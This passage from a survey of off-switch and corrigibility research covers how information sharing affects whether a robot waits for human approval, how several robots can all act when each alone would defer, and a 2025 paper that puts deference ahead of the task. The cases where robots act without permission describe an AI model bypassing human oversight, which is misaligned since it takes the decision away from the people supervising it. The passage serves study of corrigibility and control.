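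If the robot knows nothing relevant that the human doesn't, or can tell her everything it has observed, some optimal policy has it always wait. Otherwise, giving the human more information can make the robot wait less often. In a version of the example with three operating systems, the robot always waited when the woman could see only the first digit of the version number. When she could see the full number, the best plan was for the robot to run one type of code without asking, and the expected payoff rose from 1 to 4/3. Garber and colleagues also show that letting the robot send a limited message can reduce how often it waits.

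These policies maximize the players' shared payoff, so acting without permission does no harm on average if that payoff captures everything the human cares about. Garber and colleagues worry that it may leave something out.

### Several robots and a separate rule for deference

Agrawal and colleagues show that robots that would each wait when alone may not wait as a group. Suppose two robots each expect their own action to be worth 1.5, with a variance of 4 and α = 1. The limit for waiting is 2, so each would wait if the other were switched off. Suppose also that carrying out both actions brings an extra benefit of 1. If one robot acts, the other expects its own action to add 2.5, which is above the limit, so it acts too. Once both are acting, neither can do better by waiting. They prove that this problem cannot arise if the values of the separate actions add up, but can if the actions interact.

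Other researchers no longer rely on uncertainty alone to produce deference. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives an agent five separate objectives: deferring to the human, keeping the off switch accessible, telling the truth, limiting side effects and doing the task. Their weights put safety ahead of the task. The paper proves that the agent defers in a single-round game with private information. For longer tasks, it proves a bound on the probability of a safety violation that holds even if the agent has learned each objective with a small error.

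The designers still have to define deference and the other safety objectives well enough for the agent to learn them, but the agent's willingness to wait no longer depends on its posterior over the human's reward. On the toll road, a robot that put deference first would let the driver decide after one observed trip, with an expected loss of 0.01.
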